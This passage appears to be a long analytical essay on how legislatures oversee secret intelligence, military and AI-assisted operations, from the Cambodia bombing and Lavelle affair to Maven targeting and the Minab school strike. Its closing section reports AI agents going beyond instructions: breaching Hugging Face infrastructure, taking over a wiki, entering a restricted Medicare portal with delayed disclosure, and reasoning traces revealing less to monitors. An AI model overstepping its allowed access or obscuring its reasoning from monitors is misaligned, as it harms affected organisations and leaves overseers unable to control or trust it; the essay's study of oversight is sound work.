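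Snowden probably did more damage than any committee. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of which had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Most of the supporting evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how much harm followed. The risk of such damage is a good reason to limit who learns operational details and when, but it does not justify keeping a programme from the full committees for four years. Snowden's leak also suggests that lawful channels that achieve nothing are a security risk.

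### When oversight worked

A legal duty to notify helped most when it was specific. The general standard for intelligence activities, "fully and currently informed", let Casey argue that a passing mention of the harbour mining was enough. The requirement for a finding is harder to evade because it specifies a signature, a deadline and contents. The surveillance court's rules were also specific, so Justice Department lawyers could compare the NSA's conduct with them.

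Even an honest briefing contains only what the briefer thinks is relevant. The Senate's study of CIA interrogation revealed far more than years of briefings had, because Senate staff could compare what the agency had told Congress with what CIA officers had written at the time. Before 1974, congressional overseers could rarely have made this comparison because they kept few records.

Someone also has to read the documents. In 1984 senators worried that weapons for Afghan rebels were disappearing on the way through Pakistan. A staff member went there to trace the supply line, despite objections from CIA officers. Few people are available for such work. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that often fewer than ten staff members have access to a given issue. The Government Accountability Office could have helped, but according to Zegart only 73 of its employees were cleared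 for the most sensitive material.

Legislators usually needed someone inside an agency who was willing to report a problem. Congress gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989 because it thought the agency had policed itself poorly before Iran-Contra, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. Some CIA employees later took their concerns about the agency's interrogation programme to the inspector general, John Helgerson. His secret report of May 2004 found that interrogators had used unauthorised methods and had waterboarded one prisoner 183 times. The Senate published the summary of its own report on the programme ten years later.

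Employees who report wrongdoing take a considerable risk. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained to Congress and the Pentagon's inspector general about a wasteful surveillance project, and later talked to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, then dropped those charges when he agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour. Snowden cited Drake's treatment as a reason for going to the press.

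A 1998 law lets intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. If it seems credible, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this process to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the committees. Atkinson told them that it existed, and they obtained it within weeks. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April, saying he had lost confidence in him.

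## How have military operations been kept from legislatures?

The rules on findings and urgent concerns were written for intelligence agencies. Armed forces also run secret operations, and legislators have sometimes learned of them years late. In the best-documented cases, civilians at the top of government usually knew about the operations while the legislature did not.

### The secret bombing of Cambodia

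On 18 March 1969, American B-52s began bombing North Vietnamese bases in officially neutral Cambodia. President Nixon kept the raids secret because he feared that a wider war would set off protests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* describes how crews prepared for targets in South Vietnam, then received orders in flight to bomb places across the border. Official reports listed the original targets, and staff destroyed the records of the real ones.

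Major Hal Knight, who supervised radar crews in South Vietnam, carried out part of this scheme. According to American Heritage, a courier from General Creighton Abrams's headquarters brought him the real coordinates. Knight burned the evidence afterwards, while false information went into the Pentagon's computers.

In May 1969, The New York Times reported raids on Cambodia, but the government did not confirm the story and Congress did little to pursue it. When Nixon announced a ground invasion of Cambodia on television in April 1970, he claimed that American policy since 1954 had been "to scrupulously respect the neutrality of the Cambodian people" (The Intercept, 2023).

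The secret lasted until July 1973, when Knight testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon had left the raids out of even classified bombing statistics it gave the committee. Melvin Laird, who had been defense secretary during the raids, insisted for three weeks that he had never ordered anyone to falsify documents. The committee then released a top-secret memorandum from November 1969 that, Time reported, showed he had approved the false reports.

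In this case civilians deceived the legislature and officers helped them. Knight was not shirking in Feaver's sense, because he was doing what the president wanted. Nixon had told a few sympathetic legislators, who knew more than some of his own officials. Clodfelter's *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (2026) notes that Nixon did not inform the secretary of the air force, the civilian in charge of the service that flew the bombers.

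Congress ended the bombing of Cambodia on 15 August 1973 by cutting off funds. That November it overrode Nixon's veto to pass the War Powers Resolution, which requires presidents to report within 48 hours when they send forces into hostilities. The House Judiciary Committee later voted 26 to 12 against making the concealment of the bombing a ground for impeaching Nixon. Much later, *Bombs Over Cambodia* used an air force database to show that American aircraft had been bombing the country since 1965, under President Johnson.

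### General Lavelle's reports

A year before Knight testified, Congress had investigated false reports about raids on North Vietnam. The United States had halted its regular bombing there in 1968, but fighters escorting reconnaissance aircraft could still attack air defences that fired at American aircraft or were "activated against" them. Pilots heard a tone in their headsets when a radar locked on.

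General John Lavelle took command of the air force in Vietnam in July 1971. Clodfelter, a historian and former air force officer, explains that by then the North Vietnamese had linked their radars, so missile crews could turn on their own radars for only an instant, giving pilots almost no warning. Lavelle concluded that the defences were always activated against his aircraft and began planning strikes on that basis.

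On 23 January 1972 a raid on an airfield at Dong Hoi met no enemy fire. Lavelle, listening at headquarters, said that the crew could not report "no reaction". He later testified that he had meant them to report a reaction by radar, but his director of operations told the unit to report that the enemy had shot at them. The computerised form listed missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and fighters as enemy reactions, but not radar, so analysts chose anti-aircraft guns. They made similar entries after later raids.

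Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist who worked on these reports, wrote to his senator. His letter reached the air force's chief of staff, General John Ryan, in early March, four months after the first disputed raid. An inspector general found that 28 missions had broken the rules. Ryan removed Lavelle from command and announced that Lavelle had retired "for personal and health reasons". The New York Times soon reported that this explanation was incomplete, and both armed services committees held hearings. The Senate committee voted 14 to 2 to retire Lavelle as a major general, two ranks below the one he had held.

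Many newspapers concluded that Lavelle had been waging a private war. In 2007 Air Force Magazine published an article on White House recordings that implicated President Nixon. On 3 February 1972 Nixon had told his ambassador in Saigon that Abrams, Lavelle's superior, could hit missile sites whether or not they had fired, and added, "Do it, but don't say it." That June he privately told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that he did not want a man "persecuted for doing what he thought was right". Two weeks later he told reporters that Lavelle had exceeded his authority.

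Clodfelter argues that Congress should restore Lavelle's full rank. The recordings are strong evidence about the raids after 3 February, which are most of the disputed raids, but they cannot show that Nixon had approved the earlier ones. For those, the case rests heavily on Lavelle's memory of a conversation in which Laird urged him to make the most of his existing authority. Congress has only partly restored his rank, raising it by one grade in the fiscal 2025 defence law.

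Officers filed false reports, whether or not General Lavelle intended them to. But accurate summaries of the later raids reached Nixon through Abrams and Laird. Nixon let the Senate punish Lavelle without admitting what he himself had allowed. Congress learned of the raids within months but did not learn of the president's part in them for 35 years.

In 1972 analysts entered something false on the form partly because it had no place for what Lavelle says he meant. Computer records may not settle such disputes either, because a log of what an AI system did will contain only the categories its designers thought to include.

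### Niger

Legislators can also overlook an operation that the government has told them about. On 4 October 2017, militants killed four American soldiers near the village of Tongo Tongo in Niger. Global News reported that neither Senator Lindsey Graham, a member of the Armed Services Committee, nor Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had known there were 1,000 troops in the country. PBS's *Senators diverge on Niger ambush after classified briefing* reported that John McCain, who chaired the committee, threatened a subpoena to get information.

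Yet the White House had been notifying Congress of the Niger deployment since February 2013. CNAS's *Working Case Study* (2020) found that the last report before the ambush listed 645 troops, while about 800 were there at the time of the attack. Task & Purpose's *Lindsey Graham Damn Well Knew We Were In Niger* argued that the senator could not have been surprised. Pentagon staff told CNAS that they had struggled to get African deployments onto the agenda of congressional briefings, which members and their staff often missed.

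The notices did not make clear what the soldiers were doing. They described "combat-equipped" forces, a legal term that few legislators understood, and the Pentagon did not count it as combat when soldiers accompanied local troops on dangerous missions. Months after the ambush, the administration told Congress that the soldiers had fought under the 2001 law authorising force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. The administration had not said in its last report before the ambush that this law applied in Niger.

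Officers also misinformed their own superiors. The team's first plan for the mission was inaccurate, so the wrong level of command approved it. Some congressional staff suspected the Pentagon of hiding the true scope of its operations, but CNAS found no evidence that American forces were deliberately abusing their authority. It put much of the blame on confusion about which laws covered which activities, and on committees that each had only part of the information. Congress later tightened the reporting rules for sensitive military operations.

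A military AI system could go unnoticed in much the same way. If a yearly report mentioned software for "intelligence support", few legislators would guess that commanders were using it to choose targets.

### Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives stored there blew up, destroying hundreds of buildings and killing at least 70 civilians.

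According to a Dutch Ministry of Defence letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), the commander of the Dutch detachment phoned the ministry within hours to warn that civilians might have died. On 9 June the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis, and her senior officials watched video of the damage. On 15 June the ministry received an American assessment that the claims of civilian casualties were credible. Airwars reports that about a week later Hennis told parliament there had been "no Dutch involvement in civilian casualties".

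The broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed the Dutch role on 18 October 2019. Hennis had already resigned over an unrelated accident, and her successor, Ank Bijleveld, confirmed the strike on 4 November and admitted that parliament had received incorrect information. Bijleveld's own account had errors too. The Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), an independent commission of inquiry, found that she had described the 70 dead as a mixture of fighters and civilians, although the Americans counted 70 civilians. A motion of no confidence in the government failed in November 2019.

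The commission also criticised what Hennis had told parliament about the type of mission, the way the weapons were used and the number of casualties. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) adds that she had told MPs the pilot could have called off the attack, when the pilot had no say. A minister could easily give parliament the same false assurance about an autonomous weapon, and might believe it.

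In March 2025, two months after the commission reported, the ministry found cockpit video it had told the commission no longer existed. A second inquiry blamed poor archives and misunderstandings and found no sign that anyone had hidden the video on purpose. The first commission reopened its work and concluded in January 2026 that the ministry had obstructed democratic control to an unacceptable degree.

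A third inquiry cleared the detachment commander, whose written report had not mentioned civilian deaths. Only one of more than 500 such reports from the campaign mentioned suspected civilian deaths, because commanders wrote down only what they could establish as fact. The detachment commander had warned his civilian superiors by phone, and it was the minister who misinformed parliament. Just Security reports that the government accepted all of the commission's recommendations in March 2025. Since 2020, rules have required the ministry to tell parliament within a week of opening an inquiry into suspected civilian casualties.

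### Legal ways to stay out of sight

The law often lets a government tell very few people about an operation, so it may not need to falsify anything to keep the operation quiet. In the United States, only people on an approved list can see the secrets of a special access programme, and a top-secret clearance alone does not give someone access. The Pentagon must report on these programmes to the congressional defence committees every year and give 30 days' notice before starting one. But if the secretary of defense decides that an ordinary report would harm national security, the Pentagon has to inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

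Such secrecy can protect a real advantage. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, but the air force did not acknowledge it until 1988. Secrecy can also hide a failure from the civilians in charge. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12, a secret attack aircraft for the navy, was on track. Within weeks its makers admitted that it was badly late and over budget. A navy inquiry found that some analysts had foreseen the trouble, but their warnings had not reached Cheney. He cancelled the aircraft in January 1991. A secret AI programme would have the same weakness, since few of the people able to find its faults would have access to it.

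The government can also influence which legislators hear about an operation by choosing the legal authority for it. Title 10 of the US Code covers military activities, which the Pentagon reports to the armed services and appropriations committees. Title 50 covers intelligence activities, including covert action, which the government reports to the intelligence committees. The covert action law exempts "traditional military activities", and lawyers have argued for decades about what these include. The military planned the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and navy commandos carried it out, but they were working under the CIA's authority. In 2018 Congress classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, so the armed forces can conduct them without the written presidential finding that covert action requires.

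Malik and colleagues see a gap in the military reporting rules. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to kill or capture someone outside a declared war zone. But it covers offensive cyber operations in quarterly briefings, which need not identify individual deployments.

The gap is narrower than they suggest, because the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* sets a 48-hour deadline for notifying Congress of those operations too. A neighbouring section, *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*, sets the same deadline for the use of an approved cyber weapon.

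| Activity | When Congress must hear | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Normally before it begins | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders |
| Sensitive military operation | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees |
| Use of an approved cyber weapon | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees |
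| Other offensive military cyber operations | In a quarterly briefing | Defence committees |
| Legal reviews of cyber weapons | Quarterly, as combined results | Defence committees |

All three 48-hour deadlines start when the operation takes place, not when it is authorised. Whether a cyber operation counts as sensitive depends partly on the Pentagon's own estimate of its risks. An autonomous cyber agent might work inside foreign networks for months under one authorisation, and it is unclear whether the 48 hours would start when operators released it or when it first caused damage.

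### Stuxnet

Stuxnet shows how little outsiders can establish about a secret cyber operation, even one that goes wrong in public. The computer worm spread far beyond the Iranian plant it was meant to sabotage. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported that President Bush had begun the operation with Israel's help and that President Obama had expanded it. The American government has never officially acknowledged the operation. Malik and colleagues consider the technical evidence of the worm's origin strong, but they find no public record of which unit or commander authorised its use.

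The claim that no congressional committee heard about Stuxnet beforehand relies on Sanger's book, so it is weaker than it sounds. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee when the book appeared, said readers could learn more from it than she had learned as chairman. This suggests that her briefings lacked detail, but it does not show that she received none.

The executive branch could have lawfully kept Stuxnet from most members of Congress. If it was a covert action under Title 50, the president could have told only eight congressional leaders. If it was a military operation under Title 10, it predated the 48-hour rules for notifying Congress of cyber operations.

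### Could a legislature hear in time?

In October 2026 Malik and colleagues compared bodies that oversee secret activities in six democracies. They read the laws behind each body and scored it on whether it has a legal right to secret information, can compel evidence, can meet in private, can publish findings, and has a remit that includes AI or cyber operations.

Every body studied except India's had some legal claim to secret information and could meet in private. But at most one, the American intelligence committees, could receive a report on a particular autonomous cyber weapon as the government authorised it, and only for operations under Title 50.

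| Oversight body | Right to secret information | Obstacle to learning of one deployment |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Yes | Military operations under Title 10 go to other committees |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Cannot normally examine an ongoing operation |
| Australian Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | Cannot review particular past, current or proposed operations |
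| French parliamentary delegation on intelligence | Yes | Cannot see ongoing operations or the instructions for them |
| German Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Yes, but the government can sometimes refuse | Covers the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian Standing Committee on Defence | No | Depends on what the government volunteers |

Malik and colleagues suggest that this resulted from a bargain. Governments agreed to share secrets with legislators on condition that legislators did not second-guess operations in progress, and the same statute often contains both terms.

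They prefer Canada's version of this arrangement. Its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians can review any national security activity unless it is still under way and a minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and the restriction ends when the operation does. The model is imperfect because the prime minister has a large say in choosing the committee's members and can have secret material removed from its reports.

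The proposal adds a requirement that the government notify a designated committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for an offensive cyber operation that might affect civilian infrastructure. The government would have to confirm that officials had established who was deploying and commanding the system and had weighed the likely harm against the military benefit. It would also identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, without handing over the underlying intelligence. A minister could postpone the committee's review while the operation ran, under the same conditions as in Canada. The committee would eventually publish a censored summary.

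Members could question the technical reviewers in private to discourage empty paperwork. Malik and colleagues reason that officials can easily write a false assurance but would struggle to keep a false story consistent through several rounds of questions. In the terms McCubbins and Schwartz used for Congress, the notice would work as a fire alarm and the questioning as a police patrol. Malik and colleagues admit that nobody has tested this idea on secret operations. The repeated lies to committees during Iran-Contra are a reason for caution.

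The proposal has other gaps. A cyber agent might finish its work well before the 72 hours were up. The duty would not cover defensive tools, so officials would have a reason to call an operation defensive. The paper also points out that a government could avoid the duty by never formally deciding that a system met the criteria, and it would close this loophole by tying the notice to the authorisation instead.

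Their comparison covers only cyber operations, so it does not show whether a legislature could learn about a targeting model or an armed drone. The authors also did the scoring themselves, and checked it by giving the same task to three separate runs of a language model. The runs agreed closely with one another overall (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but kappa was only 0.24 on whether a body can compel evidence. They matched the authors' scores exactly in just 53 per cent of cases, but were nearly always within one step. All three runs found that only the American committees could clearly receive the notice. Runs of one model may share its misreadings, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right.

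The study seems to read at least one law, the British statute, too strictly. The statute also lets the committee consider an operation if the prime minister asks it to, or if the government volunteers the information. A British government could therefore lawfully tell the committee about an autonomous cyber weapon on the day it authorised one. The study better supports the claim that almost no government is required to tell its legislature in time.

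### Germany's approval rule

Germany requires parliamentary approval for ordinary deployments, not just notice. In July 1994 its Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government must get this approval from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before sending armed forces on armed operations abroad. A 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government must state the mission, its legal basis, the area, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the expected cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can later withdraw its approval. In an emergency the government may act first and seek approval afterwards.

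The Bundestag has approved almost every deployment governments have proposed, partly because ministers negotiate with their own side before the vote. Even so, members learn where German troops are going and why. Graham said he had not known this about American troops in Niger. Telling the Bundestag about a deployment also reveals it to an enemy. For secret special forces missions, the government briefs only a few senior members.

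A legislature that approves a military operation may still not get honest reports about it. The Bundestag had approved Germany's mission in Afghanistan when, on 4 September 2009, a German colonel in Kunduz called in an American air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The strike killed dozens of civilians, but the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, at first insisted that only Taliban fighters had died. That November the Bundestag learned from the newspaper Bild that the defence ministry had received early evidence of civilian casualties. Jung, who had since moved to another ministry, resigned.

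The rule would also be hard to apply to software, because it covers soldiers who take part in armed operations abroad. A cyber agent could attack a foreign network from a base in Germany without any soldier leaving the country, and lawyers disagree about when that would need a vote. The rule would be easier to apply to armed drones that went abroad with German troops. A mandate already limits the number of soldiers and the area in which they may operate, and the Bundestag could insist that it also state which autonomous weapons the soldiers may take and what those weapons may attack.

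## What makes military AI harder to supervise than earlier weapons?

The Bundestag can limit a deployment to a certain number of soldiers and a certain area, because both are easy to state and fairly easy to check. An AI system is harder to check, because even an inspector with full access may not be able to work out why it recommended a particular target, and very few inspectors have full access.

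### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that government secrecy and opaque software make each other worse. She makes this argument in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and in a 2025 book with the same main title. The first black box is classification, which keeps outsiders from seeing what the executive decides and why. The second is the AI model, whose users and even programmers often cannot tell how it reached a recommendation. Deeks does not assume that officials act in bad faith, and she points out that secrecy also protects sloppiness and groupthink.

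Overseers can usually work around either opacity or secrecy alone. Outside researchers can test an opaque commercial model by giving it thousands of questions, and an inspector with security clearance can ask the author of a secret war plan to justify it. If a military model is both opaque and secret, outsiders cannot test it, and the officer who used it may not be able to justify its output.

Government lawyers face this problem first because they must judge whether an operation is lawful before it happens. For a strike, they need to know what evidence shows that the target is military. If a model supplied that evidence, they also need to know how often it is wrong in similar conditions and what data it was trained on. Patel (2025) notes in a book review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, that lawyers will struggle to trace this data, especially when a contractor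 trained the model.

Legislators need to know enough to decide what to fund, restrict or investigate. Deeks warns that they may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed or whether it contributed to civilian deaths. They may not even know that an intelligence report they are reading came partly from AI, so they could easily miss the incidents most worth investigating.

Inspectors general can read secret files and question staff, but questioning people about a decision helps only if they had reasons for it. An analyst who accepted a model's ranking can truthfully say little more than that they accepted it. Judges need someone to bring a case, but a family whose house has been bombed cannot tell from the damage whether software helped to choose the house. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos 2026) reports Deeks's view that courts also defer heavily to the executive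 on national security.

An American raid in Syria in October 2019 shows how the use of military AI can go unexamined. While special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Project Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the strike killed two farm workers on their way home and tore off a third man's arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Few people then knew that AI had been involved, so hardly anyone could ask whether it had contributed to the mistake.

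### A system that is always running

Deeks wants Congress to require reports on high-risk AI, modelled partly on covert action reporting. Faiza Patel, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects that this kind of law was designed for separate, identifiable events. A presidential finding covers a particular covert action, and a war powers report covers a particular use of troops. AI that supports commanders may run continuously, so Congress would first have to decide which AI-influenced decisions are worth reporting.

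The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI platform for targeting. At one American headquarters in 2024, a single Maven map drew on 179 sources of data, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets in drone or satellite video. A user can pick a target, compare the aircraft and weapons available to strike it, order the strike and watch the result. Language models summarise documents and look for patterns.

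CSIS estimates from the company's growth claims that the platform has about 80,000 users. If each user acted on ten outputs a day, there would be 800,000 events to report daily, more than any committee could read. Congress could read a single notice sent when the Pentagon adopted the system, but would learn nothing from it about what happened afterwards.

Despite Patel's objection, Congress could still usefully ask for reports on certain events, such as a new use, a new model or a strike that killed civilians. But reporting on such strikes works only if someone investigates them and finds out what part the software played.

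### Updates, tests and contractors

A software update can quickly make an inspection out of date, which was seldom a problem with earlier weapons. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, reports that after a strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, American officials and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. The system now flags inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, which is probably an improvement.

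The language model inside the platform can change too. According to CSIS, the platform has relied on Anthropic's Claude, but after a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the company in 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Claude within six months. Other companies have agreed to provide models for classified networks, so one of them may replace it. A new model may summarise the same intelligence differently, even if the officer's interface looks the same.

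Performance can also change without any change to the software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) describes "brittleness", a sharp drop in performance when conditions differ from those in training, sometimes in ways a person would think irrelevant. A model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models are probably better, but a commander needs to know how accurate a system is in current conditions as well as on average.

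Testers cannot cover every situation a system might face, as a rough calculation shows. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Suppose they want that assurance for every combination of five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three sensor states and five enemy tricks. They would need about 900,000 trials to cover all 300 combinations. A simulator could run that many, but only for tricks the testers had thought of, and a competent enemy will look for others.

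Contractors often hold information that would help testers choose their trials. Deeks, whom Patel quotes, warns that companies "could be careless or untruthful about the training data they use" or could refuse to share it. Without the data, the government cannot check whether most of the pictures of enemy vehicles came from a single region, or whether the test images were also in the training set, which would make a model look better than it is.

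### Is human approval real?

Governments usually answer such worries by promising that a person will approve each use of force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Patel notes that it gives no guidance on what is appropriate or who decides. Approval is only nominal if the person giving it has no time to find a mistake or nothing to check the machine's output against.

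The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and had marked as many as 37,000 early in the war. A check of a sample had suggested that about one in ten was marked by mistake. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and called himself a "stamp of approval".

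If these figures are right, the list wrongly included around 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Confirming that a target was male would have removed some of the women, but very few of the men the system had wrongly marked.

The Israeli army denied the account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. The officers were anonymous and the army published no records, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would settle much of it.

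Experiments make the officers' account plausible, although they cannot confirm it. In a 1999 study of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated aids, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users noticed the event about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about two-thirds of its users followed it, even though the other instruments showed it was wrong.

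People who know more about AI may be less prone to relying on it too much. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training could therefore help, though a short course might leave officers with only the level of knowledge at which people trust AI most.

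Officers are more willing to trust AI when humans oversee it, according to surveys at American war colleges by Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College. This is reasonable, but it could also mislead them, since each officer may relax because someone else is supposed to be checking. The surveys also measure what officers think in a classroom, which may differ from how they act in combat. In combat in 2003, crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust its software.

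Speed makes checking harder still. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. If each group had to deal with 1,000 targets in 24 hours and worked without a break, the larger group would have 48 hours of staff time for each target and the smaller one 29 minutes. Much of the saved time used to go on collecting data, so scrutiny may have fallen by less than staff time. But staff who spent days on a target had more chances to notice that something was wrong with it.

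### AI targeting in the Iran war

American forces used such a system on a much larger scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence on each target.

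On the first day, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood beside buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and American records still listed it as a military site.

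In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building had changed, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that people reviewed the building several times but nobody corrected the entry.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. Officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the human analysts who built the target list over many years. They thought software could have spotted the school by comparing satellite images, or even searching the internet. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff at Central Command, the American headquarters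 for the Middle East, trusted its recommendations too much.

Both accounts can be true. People put the error in the database, the software repeated it, and other people approved the result, perhaps thinking someone had already checked it. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. That would satisfy most definitions of human control, but the person may still have had no real chance of noticing the school.

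Responsibility for the strike is spread just as widely. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the target database, Palantir built the platform, Anthropic supplied a language model, and Central Command chose the targets. An American official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). Each organisation can therefore point to a real mistake by another, and in Feaver's theory this sort of confusion weakens deterrence.

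Civilians outside the executive have learned very little through official channels. In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the military had used AI in its strikes. CNN's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, and that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to what investigators learned from interviews. The official quoted above replied that an independent inquiry had replaced the review, and that the inquiry's findings had reached Central Command in April.

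In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. Voters chose a new Congress on 3 November without seeing the findings, and O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

It is also unclear whether AI has made American strikes safer for civilians. Shabibi's investigation of early uses of Maven, conducted with the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. Civilian deaths rose after the military introduced it, but the software may not have caused the rise, because the number and type of strikes may have changed too. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can make such errors happen faster.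 He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

In Minab the software seems to have done roughly what its designers intended, but with bad data. AI agents can also do things nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. Researchers later documented that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German-language wiki. OpenAI had known about the takeover for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it had not announced the takeover because it considered the incident similar to ones it had already disclosed.

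These agents belonged to a developer and were not military systems, but government testers have seen related behaviour. Scientific American reports that agents tested by Britain's AI Security Institute went beyond their instructions in some runs, even though they could have completed the task as intended. Some of the institute's prompts were misconfigured, which may partly explain this. The institute also had no purpose-built system for monitoring the tests as they ran.

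A government may not learn what an AI system has done until months later, as happened in Australia. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI notified the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026), and said it had found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Emails and texts described in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) show further delays among officials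 in Canberra.

A rule requiring officials to report to a legislature within 48 hours would not have helped the Australian government during those 84 days, because officials cannot report what they do not know. If a military agent went astray on a foreign network, the network's owner might keep quiet or treat the intrusion as a deliberate attack. Ministers would then depend on the operators or the supplier to notice what had happened and admit it.

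Newer models may also be harder to monitor. Many write out their reasoning in ordinary language as they work, and monitors can read this text for signs of trouble. Fortune (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of its Astra model, the text could reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. OpenAI promised a new framework for reporting incidents, but some safety researchers objected that it would be voluntary.

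### Could AI be easier to audit than soldiers?

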